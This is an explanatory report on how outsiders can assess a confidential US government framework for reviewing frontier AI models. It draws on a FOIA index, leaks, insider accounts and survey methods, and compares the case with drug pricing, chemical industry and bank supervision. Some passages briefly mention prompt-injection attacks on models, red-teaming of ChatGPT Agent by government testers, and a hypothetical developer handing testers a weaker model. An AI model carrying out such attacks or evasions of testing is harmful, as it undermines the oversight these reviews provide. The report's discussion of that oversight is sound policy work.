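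As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether these exemptions apply.

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security reasons. In its letter, the government applied the exemption to the framework and the 28 messages, saying that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

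Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Protect Democracy had described as about to expire. According to the complaint, the act protects information that participants share. That might include something a company told the government about its customers' security. It is harder to see why it would include a rulebook that the government wrote itself, unless the rulebook repeats what companies had shared.

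Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. The government claimed it only for the 28 messages, arguing that officials had derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. That argument is reasonable for a full customer list but weaker for the partners' names, which also show the government's decision about who may use a powerful model before everyone else. A partner's name might still reveal that it is a customer, so the public interest in that decision conflicts with commercial confidentiality.

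Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications. The government invoked three privileges under it, which cover communications with the president, advice between a lawyer and a client, and deliberation before a decision. The draft executive order fits all three fairly well. Officials wrote it before the president decided what to sign, and it includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice.

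The framework fits much less well, because a completed framework is the outcome of deliberation and this one exists to guide dealings with private companies. In another case, the administration claimed presidential privilege for a more typical document when it refused to release a memo in which Pam Bondi, then attorney general, gave the legal justification for the president to accept a jet from Qatar. An official defended the refusal by saying that the law protects memos from cabinet secretaries that advise the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). That defence would cover a memo recommending that the president adopt the framework, but not obviously the framework itself, which officials then discussed with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

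These objections may not be enough to get the framework released, because the government has claimed three exemptions and any one of them is sufficient to withhold a passage. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) summarizes a 2025 ruling in which the court treated Exemptions 1 and 3 together because both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. But the Exemption 3 claim in that case rested on a different statute, the National Security Act. In the Protect Democracy case, a judge would probably have to decide separately whether the framework is properly classified and whether it contains information that the cybersecurity law protects.

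### What outsiders can infer from the index

The most basic inference from the index is that the framework exists as a finished written text. Before October 30, the public had only an anonymous official's word for this. The index also confirms that officials met their August 1 deadline with one day to spare.

The text's seven pages are enough to set out who does what and how long each step takes, but probably not to explain in detail how to test a model's hacking ability, store the model safely, choose trusted partners and settle disputes with a developer. Some of that detail must be in other documents, such as the classified benchmarks, or officials must be deciding it case by case. To judge the design, an evaluator would probably need more than the seven pages.

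#### Officials chose partners before the framework was finished

The earliest of the 28 messages is from June 25, and the framework is from July 31, so for at least 36 days officials were telling AI labs which partners could have early access while the framework was incomplete.

In its complaint, Protect Democracy describes how the Commerce Department's June 12 directive led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. At first, only trusted partners designated by government agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The department lifted its controls on June 30. Protect Democracy also cites a June 26 CNBC report that OpenAI had limited new models to trusted partners at the government's request. A June 25 message would fit either episode.

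An evaluator who treats August 1 as the start of the arrangement and compares companies' conduct before and after that date could underestimate the framework's effect. If the new practice had already changed how companies released models in late June, the comparison would count those changes as part of the "before" period.

It also matters for the process question, because officials made at least some of their early choices without a final text to follow. They may have used a draft, the executive order or unwritten criteria. The messages average fewer than two pages each, which suggests that they are mostly lists or short notices with little reasoning. If so, releasing them would reveal who got access but perhaps not why.

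The dates also show that officials were using the arrangement. They sent 28 messages in 12 weeks, and the index describes the partners as cleared for early access to "a covered model". Officials therefore treated at least one model as covered, or described it that way afterwards. This partly solves the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, where observers cannot tell whether a silent party has any information. But it helps little with any particular model, because outsiders don't know which model each message concerned, or whether all 28 concerned the same one.

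#### The exemptions that the government did not claim

The government had every reason to claim each exemption it thought would apply, so the gaps in the table's last column are also evidence.

The agency did not claim Exemption 4 for the seven-page framework, so it apparently does not maintain that the framework contains confidential commercial information. This supports the view that trade secrets are little reason to hide an agreement's terms.

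It also did not claim Exemption 1 for the draft executive order or the legal discussion in it. The stated reason for withholding the government's view of its own legal authority is therefore privilege, not national security. Privilege is easier to waive, and as far as the index shows, the president could publish the legal reasoning without declassifying anything.

The government did not claim Exemption 5 for the 28 messages. That makes sense if the messages announced decisions to people outside the government, and it means the government is not withholding them to protect candour among officials. These inferences depend on the government's first attempt at an index, however, and it may try to add exemptions later.

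#### The only record on legal authority came first

The government identified the May 24 draft order as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. President Trump had just postponed signing an earlier version amid an internal debate about how to balance oversight and innovation, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The draft in the index was therefore written while officials were still deciding what the order would do.

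The four agencies apparently found no later record identifying the legal authority for the framework, and they listed none for GOLD EAGLE, which the White House announced seven weeks after the date of the draft. This gives some support to Protect Democracy's allegation that the administration set up the reviews without legal authority. If a detailed legal memo existed, the agencies running these programmes would likely have it.

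The evidence is far from conclusive, though. The Office of Legal Counsel is not a defendant and may have its own files. Officials may also have thought that a voluntary programme needed no further legal analysis. And the quality of the paperwork doesn't determine whether a programme is lawful.

#### No terms for GOLD EAGLE

Protect Democracy had asked for records that were given to AI companies and disclose the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no such record in the index. This absence means more than a failure to publish would, because an agency being sued for records is supposed to list any relevant record it finds, even one it intends to withhold.

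There are several possible explanations. GOLD EAGLE may have no written terms, in which case the question of compliance has no answer, even for insiders. Officials may have explained the terms aloud or shown them on a screen without handing anything over. The terms may be at the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon, which helped launch the clearinghouse but are not defendants. Or the search may have missed the terms. The June order makes the last two explanations somewhat less likely, because it gave the job of forming the clearinghouse to the Treasury, which is a defendant.

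Outsiders cannot infer anything from the lack of a list of participating companies. Protect Democracy asked for one in August but dropped that category in September, so the agencies no longer had to look for it. The lack of a later version of the framework also does not prove that officials have left it unchanged, because the request covered only the text completed by August 1.

### Is the framework classified?

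The index made a contradiction in the government's position clearer. Protect Democracy had relied on the White House official's August remark implying that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld the framework under the exemption for classified information.

Officials may have classified the document between the August remark and the October refusal, which would explain both. American classification rules allow this even after someone has requested a document, as long as a senior official takes part in the decision. But officials had already gone through the framework with a group of companies on August 4. If it was unclassified then, the government would have to explain why the same information became dangerous afterwards.

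Another possibility is that only a few passages of the document are classified. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. A framework that mentioned the threshold for a covered model, for example, might need a classified paragraph. FOIA would then require officials to black out that paragraph and release the rest, provided the parts are reasonably separable.

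The August remark may also have been careless. The official, speaking anonymously to a reporter, may have meant that the order had not classified the framework, and may not have known how officials had marked the final document. Or the government may be claiming too much in court, where it has little to lose by adding an exemption.

The later-classification and careless-remark explanations fit the refusal to release a single line better than the mixed-document explanation does. Even so, it is hard to believe that every line needs to be withheld. The framework carries out a published order, so it presumably repeats parts of that order, such as the 30-day limit and the role of trusted partners. Publishing those parts again could hardly cause grave damage. Critics of the secrecy, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted in their September letter that there might be legitimate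 reasons to withhold some portions.

The government could settle most of this without revealing any of the framework's contents. It would need to disclose when officials classified the document, who made the decision and whether every page carries a classification marking.

### What the index cannot show

The index contains none of the framework's rules, so it doesn't help answer the design question and barely helps with the compliance question. It shows that officials sent 28 messages about trusted partners, but not whether they chose those partners in the way the framework requires. It also doesn't show whether the testers found anything dangerous or whether a developer changed a model as a result.

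Even the index of records may be incomplete, since it covers only what four agencies found. The lawsuit does not name the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models are covered, or NIST, which houses CAISI. It names NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, but only through the bureau that handles export controls. The index is therefore no evidence about the CAISI testing agreements.

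Outsiders also have to trust the government's descriptions of the documents. The index has at least one small error, where two entries have the same page number. That error is trivial, but the public has no way to find a more serious one, such as a misleading description of what a message was for.

A judge can ask to read withheld material privately. The judge in *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) did so for some of the material because the government's index and sworn statements had deficiencies. The plaintiff had already won a preliminary injunction, but the court held that it applied only to records that were not exempt, and the parties had to argue about the exemptions separately. Protect Democracy could likewise win on urgency and still not see the framework.

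If a judge read the seven pages, that would be a closed review, but a narrow one. The judge would decide whether the law allows the government to withhold them. That means considering whether disclosure would be harmful, but not whether 30 days is long enough to test a frontier model or whether the rules for choosing partners are fair. A ruling for either the government or Protect Democracy would therefore not be a judgment on the framework itself.

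### The consortium template

Outsiders can read the clauses of a public template, but they don't know how far those clauses apply to the agreement that interests them. The closest public template for the CAISI agreements is the 2023 standard research agreement for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that NIST brought together to work on AI safety. Such agreements normally cover confidentiality, publication and termination, which are among the subjects NIST has disclosed least about in its separate agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

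NIST's lawyers may have started from the same form in both cases, but a form for many members doing joint research has to address different problems than an agreement with a single developer that is lending an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed. The developer has more to lose than a consortium member and more power to negotiate. NIST can also run a consortium without any particular member, but it can't have a testing agreement with OpenAI unless OpenAI accepts the terms.

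The comparison is weaker still because the template is older than the first testing agreements, and CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Even if the 2024 agreements had copied the template word for word, outsiders could not assume that the clauses remain in the current agreements.

The template is more useful as a guide to what to request. A requester could ask NIST for only one signed agreement's clauses on publication, termination and the return of models. NIST would find it harder to argue that these clauses reveal a trade secret or a hacking test than to defend withholding a whole agreement. If NIST still refused and the requester sued, the resulting index would at least show which exemptions NIST claimed for those clauses.

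## What insiders say, on and off the record

The index from the Protect Democracy lawsuit gives the framework's date and length but none of its rules. The only public descriptions of those rules come from people who have read the document or heard about it from someone who has. Their testimony could help with the design question, but how much it helps depends on what each person was able to see, what they gain by talking, and whether anyone independently confirms it.

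### Leaks about the framework

Officials went through the framework with companies on August 4, 2026, and Axios then published an account of its contents. People whom Axios described as "briefed on meetings" at the White House said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Closed models are those that developers keep on their own servers rather than releasing openly for anyone to download and run or alter. The same people said there is no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk.

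People familiar with the discussions said that during the 30-day review, fewer employees would have access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The same people said companies should preferably hand over models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

If these accounts are right, outsiders can judge some of the design. Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix what they find. Excluding open models is a more serious weakness, because a developer cannot recall an open model and users can remove its safeguards. The exclusion matters less while open models lag behind the best closed ones. But because it is based on how a developer distributes a model, it would still apply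 if open models caught up.

Axios also reported that nothing in the framework restricts open models "once they've been released". That clause alone would still let officials review an open model before release. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusion would let a developer avoid review by planning an open release.

The claim about missing definitions is harder to interpret. The Croatian news site tportal wrote in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that only developers and researchers who need the criteria for covered models will get them. So the companies may have seen no clear definition in August because officials did not show them the classified document that contained it.

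### How many origins the leaks have

A second report, from POLITICO, supports the claim about open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to these models. POLITICO granted the three anonymity to describe private conversations.

The matching reports from two news organizations may not confirm each other, because both followed the same meeting and some of the same people may have spoken to both organizations. Even if all the sources were different, they could have been repeating one official's explanation. The reports are good evidence that officials told companies about the exemption, but weaker evidence that the seven pages contain it.

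The sources have mixed interests, so they are less likely to have made up their account. Meta and Nvidia, which release open models, were at the meeting and would want customers to know about an exemption. A developer of closed models might leak the exemption to complain about it.

The anonymous accounts conflict on other points. Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that those companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the meeting. Both could be true if the companies commented on an early draft and did not see the final text. tportal repeated the claim about the draft but credited Axios, so the repetition adds no evidence.

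Accounts of who attended also differ. Sources told Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that "a variety of smaller companies" attended along with the large ones. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. "Smaller" may mean different things in the two accounts, and an attendance list would settle who was there without revealing any rule. Forlini also wrote that it was unclear whether the framework was final, but the index later resolved this.

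### What participants have said openly

Sam Altman knows firsthand how officials dealt with OpenAI. Because he speaks under his own name, readers can hold him to his words, but he also has strong reasons to choose them carefully. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*, CNBC reported that OpenAI and the White House had been discussing a possible government stake in the company for more than a year.

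Altman called the Astra review "productive", which is too vague to test. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, he also told Axios that the review was not mandatory, "But we of course did it". That does not show whether OpenAI felt free to refuse.

In July he had made a more substantial claim about GPT-5.6. Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing* reports that he told CNBC OpenAI made "many changes" during the review. He said government testers would find something, and OpenAI would either agree to fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. If officials' requests led to even one important safeguard, the reviews changed a product. But Altman named no change, and OpenAI might have found the same problems in its own tests. He also told CNBC that a company seeking broad access for its models needs people to trust its safety claims, which gives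 him a reason to emphasize how thorough the review was.

Relaying a report several times can also introduce errors. Mint reported that Altman thanked a "Director Karen Cross", apparently a mishearing of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

Altman's internal account of the same episode was less flattering to the government. On June 2 he wrote publicly that the new executive order "gets the balance right". Three weeks later he told staff, in a memo that The Information obtained and IBTimes UK summarizes, that the administration would approve GPT-5.6 customers one by one during the preview. OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not individual approval or a limit of about 20 partners at launch. On June 26 the company said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

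The memo is better evidence than the interviews because Altman was telling employees something inconvenient that they would have to act on. It also has support from the other party to the arrangement, the government, whose index lists messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, the first dated June 25. But all of this happened before officials finished the seven-page framework, so it is evidence about the practice in June, not about the framework itself.

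| Claim | Source's access | Source's interest | Independent support | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework excludes open models | Probably second-hand | Mixed | Two reports, possibly with one origin | Moderate |
| It has no clear definition of "state of the art" | Probably second-hand | Companies want clearer rules | None, and a definition may be classified | Low |
| OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 after government tests | Direct | Strong reason to claim it | None, and no change named | Low to moderate |
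| Officials approved GPT-5.6's early customers | Direct | Reason to keep quiet about it | The government's index of messages | High |
| The Astra review was "productive" | Direct | Strong reason to claim it | None possible | Very low |

### The medicine buyers' survey

Journalists depend on what insiders choose to tell them, but researchers can put the same questions to everyone in a similar position, as economists and health researchers have done with medicine prices. Drug companies publish list prices but give health systems confidential discounts so that other customers cannot demand the same deal.

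*Payers' experiences with confidential pharmaceutical price discounts* (Morgan, Vogler and Wagner, 2017) presents an anonymous survey of public and statutory health systems in high-income countries. It reports ten participants, but the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the work, lists eleven, including the systems of Australia, England, Germany and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The survey covered patented medicines for use outside hospitals.

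Respondents reported discounts in broad bands, so they could answer truthfully without disclosing the price of any particular drug. The most common band was 20% to 29%. Six participants said their system had received at least one discount of 60% or more in the previous two years, and four said that at least half the approved medicines their system covered were priced at a discount. Respondents thought the discounts were better for their own systems than for the global market, and many valued the lower prices but worried about the lack of transparency.

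*Estimating Real Prices of Medicines used in Hospitals* (Vogler, Schneider and Zimmermann, 2019) reports that the researchers received the answers anonymously. Anonymity protects respondents well, but it prevents anyone from comparing an answer with a contract, so a buyer who wanted to look like a good negotiator could exaggerate. The paper also reports that one third gave discounts above 60%, which does not match six out of ten, and outsiders cannot ask the respondents to explain the discrepancy.

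#### Later studies

No later study repeats this survey exactly, but several have put similar questions to insiders. In an earlier study in 2015, van Harten and colleagues asked 21 hospitals in 15 countries for the real prices of nine cancer drugs. Some staff refused because they feared legal consequences. After publication, the Belgian government pointed out that the true Belgian price was even lower than the one reported. The government, which knew the secret price, would probably not have offered this correction if the study had published only a vague range.

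Van Harten and other researchers returned to the subject in *Price transparency of cancer medicines* (Vancoppenolle, Franzen and colleagues, 2026). They interviewed staff at 23 hospitals in nine countries about 15 medicines. In 2023 and 2024, staff told them 2022 prices orally. Lawyers supervised the rules for keeping hospitals anonymous. Even so, 59 of the 82 invited hospitals did not take part. The results could be misleading if hospitals with unusual contracts were less likely to take part.

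Before discussing actual prices, the interviewers asked each hospital whether it thought it paid more or less than others in its country. Ten of the 20 hospitals in this comparison were wrong. Some thought their prices were low but paid up to 22% more than the national average. Insiders can therefore be honest and well informed about their own agreement but mistaken about how it compares with others. A developer that believes officials treated it fairly may not know what they offered its competitors.

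Vogler and colleagues planned a different way around the secrecy. They would ask procurement experts what discount they expected to obtain next year, but not what they currently pay, and use the answers in a statistical model. Experts can give such estimates without disclosing a contract, but researchers cannot tell how much of each estimate is guesswork.

#### Applying the survey to AI

Researchers could ask staff at developers and testing agencies how many days testers had with the model, how many of their findings led to a repair, and whether anyone outside the testing team asked for a change to the report. Staff could answer the numerical questions in ranges. Researchers would do best to question the two sides separately, because agreement between a developer's staff and government testers would be stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues.

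The main difficulty is that NIST has announced CAISI agreements with only five developers. If one reported less than a week of testing, people in the industry could probably guess which one from release dates. Researchers studying medicine prices also start from a public list price, so even a rough percentage has a clear meaning, and AI testing has no equivalent. A survey would reveal more about the CAISI agreements, which each developer negotiated separately, than about the Voluntary AI Framework, where everyone would be describing the same text.

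### Hiding answers with chance

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a survey method that hides each person's true answer even from the interviewer. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of testers have felt pressure to soften a finding. Each tester privately spins a pointer that lands on "I have felt pressure" with probability 0.75 and on "I have not felt pressure" with probability 0.25. The tester then says only whether that statement is true of them. The researcher never learns which statement it was, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the tester has felt pressure.

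The researcher can still estimate the share for the whole group. If the true share is π and the pointer picks the first statement with probability p, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Rearranging gives π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1). If 30% of testers have felt pressure, then λ = 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40. A researcher who hears "yes" from 40% of them calculates the true share as (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%.

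This method makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1). For 30 respondents that is √(0.4 × 0.6/30)/0.5, or about 18 percentage points, compared with about 8 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. A 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 30% would run from zero to about 65%, so the researcher could not tell a rare problem from one that affects most testers. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 380 respondents, which is probably more people than have worked closely on these reviews.

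Questioning every insider would not solve this. Even if the 30 people were the entire group, which would eliminate sampling error, the pointer would still add an error of about 16 points. It also protects respondents only partly. With these numbers, the probability that a particular tester felt pressure rises from 30% to 56% if they answer "yes". Lowering p to 0.6 would cut that to 39% but raise the standard error for 30 respondents to about 45 points.

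Randomised response works better when all the insiders know the same fact, such as whether the framework sets a minimum testing period, because the true answer is then the same for everyone. If nine honest people took part with p at 0.75, the majority would point to the wrong answer only about 5% of the time. But the group would have disclosed a secret term, and a nondisclosure duty might forbid taking part even though chance would hide which statement each person had answered.

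### What insiders may tell, and to whom

Insiders may be bound to secrecy by contract, law or both. *Medicine price transparency and confidential managed-entry agreements in Europe* (Russo, Carletto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22 European countries, all of which use confidential agreements with drug companies. Nondisclosure clauses require secrecy in 68% of the countries, and a specific law reinforces it in 27%. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports a similar pattern from an OECD survey, in which 32 of 43 countries had restrictive contract clauses but only nine had laws that prohibit or significantly restrict disclosing net prices.

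The difference matters because the parties to a contract can release each other from its terms but cannot waive a law. The June executive order calls for nondisclosure protections between the government and developers, and the parties could waive some of these. But if the Voluntary AI Framework is properly classified, as the government now maintains, a developer's consent would not allow an official to discuss it, and an official who did so without authorization could be prosecuted.

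Whistleblower laws create exceptions to secrecy duties. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers of frontier models to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, or to retaliate against them for doing so. These clauses cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not outside testers, government officials or most of a developer's other staff.

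A covered employee may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

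Suppose a developer gave government testers a weaker version of a model than the one it planned to release. Breaking a voluntary federal agreement does not in itself violate SB 53, but an employee who reported the deception would be protected if it created a catastrophic danger, or if the developer had made a materially false public statement about such a risk, which the law prohibits. An employee who knew only that officials had approved a favoured company's partners more quickly would probably not be protected under these clauses.

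Under SB 53, some inside knowledge reaches authorities that can investigate, but independent evaluators see little beyond the anonymized summaries the state is due to publish. A state law also cannot authorize anyone to reveal federally classified information. An employee who takes a report to a journalist instead of the Attorney General loses SB 53's protection, so sources have good reason to stay anonymous.

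## What companies' observable conduct can show

Even if insiders have good reason to keep quiet, outsiders can observe some of what a company does. AI companies publish safety documents and release models on dates that anyone can record, and companies in some industries have to report their pollution. An evaluator can compare this conduct with a public promise, or with the conduct of companies that made no promise, without knowing the terms of a confidential agreement.

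### Scoring companies against public commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. They covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Unlike the Voluntary AI Framework, the commitments are public. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used them to score the 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

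The commitments include no test of whether a company has kept them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 judgements. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers counted only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, so each company could raise its score by publishing more.

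The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest at 13.3%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, but it may still have done so. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where most of the companies scored zero. A company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it in detail, so it could get the same score as a careless one. The figures for this commitment also contain a mistake. The average is 17% in the abstract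 and 22.9% in the body, and the whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and 100% in the tables.

Points can also overstate what a company has done. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point for sharing information with the government by signing the 2024 testing agreements, but signing doesn't show whether officials then examined any models, for how long, or with which safeguards turned off.

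Companies and researchers also disagreed about what the public text meant. Meta said it had kept the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Publishing the seven pages of the Voluntary AI Framework might start similar disputes, but outsiders could take part in them.

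Other evidence gives the low scores some support. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and she also found less progress on sharing information than on technical measures such as testing and watermarking. But her method has the same weakness as the scorecard, because both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

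#### What the scores say about effects

The scorecard comes close to showing whether companies complied with a public text. It can't show whether signing changed their conduct, because every company in the sample had signed and nobody had scored them beforehand.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

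The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, had the six highest scores among the 16 companies. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, so if membership were unrelated to the scores, the probability of this result would be one in 8,008. Membership and scores are therefore almost certainly related. But the Forum may have done nothing to improve its members' conduct. They include the largest AI developers, which can afford staff to test models and write long safety documents, and this could explain their high scores. A larger sample would not solve this problem, because it comes from how companies came to be members or non-members.

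Researchers could score the September 2026 White House accord the same way, since its deadlines are public. For the Voluntary AI Framework, they could base indicators only on the executive order's outline, and the government holds most of the evidence they would need.

### What developers publish about government tests

A system card describes a new model's tests and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it on the day of release. It could be the best regular source on confidential testing, because the developer knows what officials did with its model. An evaluator would want to know whether officials tested the model before release, how long they had it, which version they used, and what the developer fixed as a result.

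Some outside reviewers have had no access before release, some have had less than a week, and others have had more than 20 business days. A statement that "external experts tested the model" could describe either of the last two cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to infer the effect of a government review from a developer's figures. It covers attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model, and reports that the share the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. American officials had reviewed Astra before its release, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to a training method in which an automated attacker keeps trying to fool the model. Even if officials had also reported weaknesses of this kind, the figure would combine their contribution with OpenAI's own work.

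System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published this one on September 3 and revised it several times that month. On September 9 it expanded the discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish, and on September 22 it corrected some health-related scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. The card has a log of these changes, which is good practice, but an evaluator studying what a developer knew at release still has to save a copy on the day the card is published.

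A developer's later statements can show more about the order of events. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third party's summary of an OpenAI update, describes the testing of ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI got early access in July 2025, which helped its staff understand how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was working with outside evaluators to find and fix such problems as they came up.

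This account shows more clearly than most what testing achieved, but it doesn't show that pre-deployment testing succeeded, because CAISI's staff attacked a product that the public could already use. Early access may have made the later discoveries possible, but it did not stop the vulnerable version from reaching customers. The summary also omits how long the early access lasted.

A developer's claim that its model was tested is more credible when the testers give their own account. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that his institute had tested Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A tester and a developer may both want their cooperation to look useful, so their agreement is better evidence that a test took place than that it was useful.

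When a system card doesn't mention government testing, it is hard to tell whether no testing took place or the developer had to keep it confidential. Governments could help by letting every developer publish the dates of access, the version tested, and the number of serious findings and repairs.

### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

Researchers studying the chemical industry had a great advantage over anyone studying AI, because they had a measure of harm that covered companies both inside and outside a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. The American chemical industry's association started the programme in 1989, when the public had a low opinion of the industry after disasters such as the one in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety management, but at first faced no explicit sanctions if they did not.

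*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. American plants have to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, whether or not their owners belong to the program, so King and Lenox did not have to inspect members' management systems or trust their progress reports. They found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong pressure from within an industry, and that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

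Without the comparison group, the study would have found falling emissions among members after 1989 and could easily have credited Responsible Care. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the whole industry had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

#### Why members might improve more slowly

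The result has several possible explanations, which lead to different conclusions about an agreement's effect. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three general problems with voluntary programmes. Under adverse selection, companies with poor records are the keenest to join because they gain most from the programme's good name. Under moral hazard, companies relax after joining because membership protects their reputation whatever they do. Free riders leave others to do the work of improving the industry's reputation and share the benefit.

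If adverse selection explains the result, Responsible Care may have had no effect. Companies whose plants were especially hard to clean up would have joined, and they would have improved slowly anyway. If moral hazard explains it, the programme made its members perform worse than they would have without it. Emissions data from before companies joined can help only partly to separate these explanations, because a company may join just when it expects trouble.

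The programme could also have done more good than the comparison suggests. If non-members copied its codes, or members shared cleaner methods with them, emissions would have fallen in both groups, and the difference between the groups would understate the benefit. This problem would be worse in AI, where developers watch each other closely and employees often move between them.

The industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the earlier codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but their research is still a good example of outsiders using public data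 to argue for checks that only someone with access could carry out.

#### What AI would need

AI has nothing like the register of toxic releases. The nearest equivalent would be a public list of incidents that every developer had to report under the same definition. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If officials published those reports by company, researchers could compare developers without seeing any agreement.

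Incident counts would be harder to interpret than emissions data. A developer with thorough monitoring would find and report more incidents than a careless one. A more widely used model would also have more incidents, so researchers would need usage data for each model. Researchers would also learn little about rare catastrophes, since an agreement could lower the probability of one for years without changing the number of ordinary incidents.

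### Two studies of bank supervisors

An agreement's effect depends partly on the officials who carry it out. American banking supervision offers evidence on how officials behave, because regulators have shared the job of supervising banks and changed what they publish.

#### Different supervisors, same bank

State and federal supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered banks. They give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5, based on factors such as capital, loan quality and management. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used these ratings in *Inconsistent Regulators* to test whether both groups applied identical rules in the same way.

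A legal timetable sets the rotation, so neither the bank nor the supervisor can choose who conducts an examination. This let the researchers compare strict and lenient supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Comparing different banks would not work, because strict supervisors might have worse banks to examine. The working paper covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010, with examinations every 12 or 18 months (American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*). One of the researchers, Amit Seru, said the results also held when they included banks with worse ratings.

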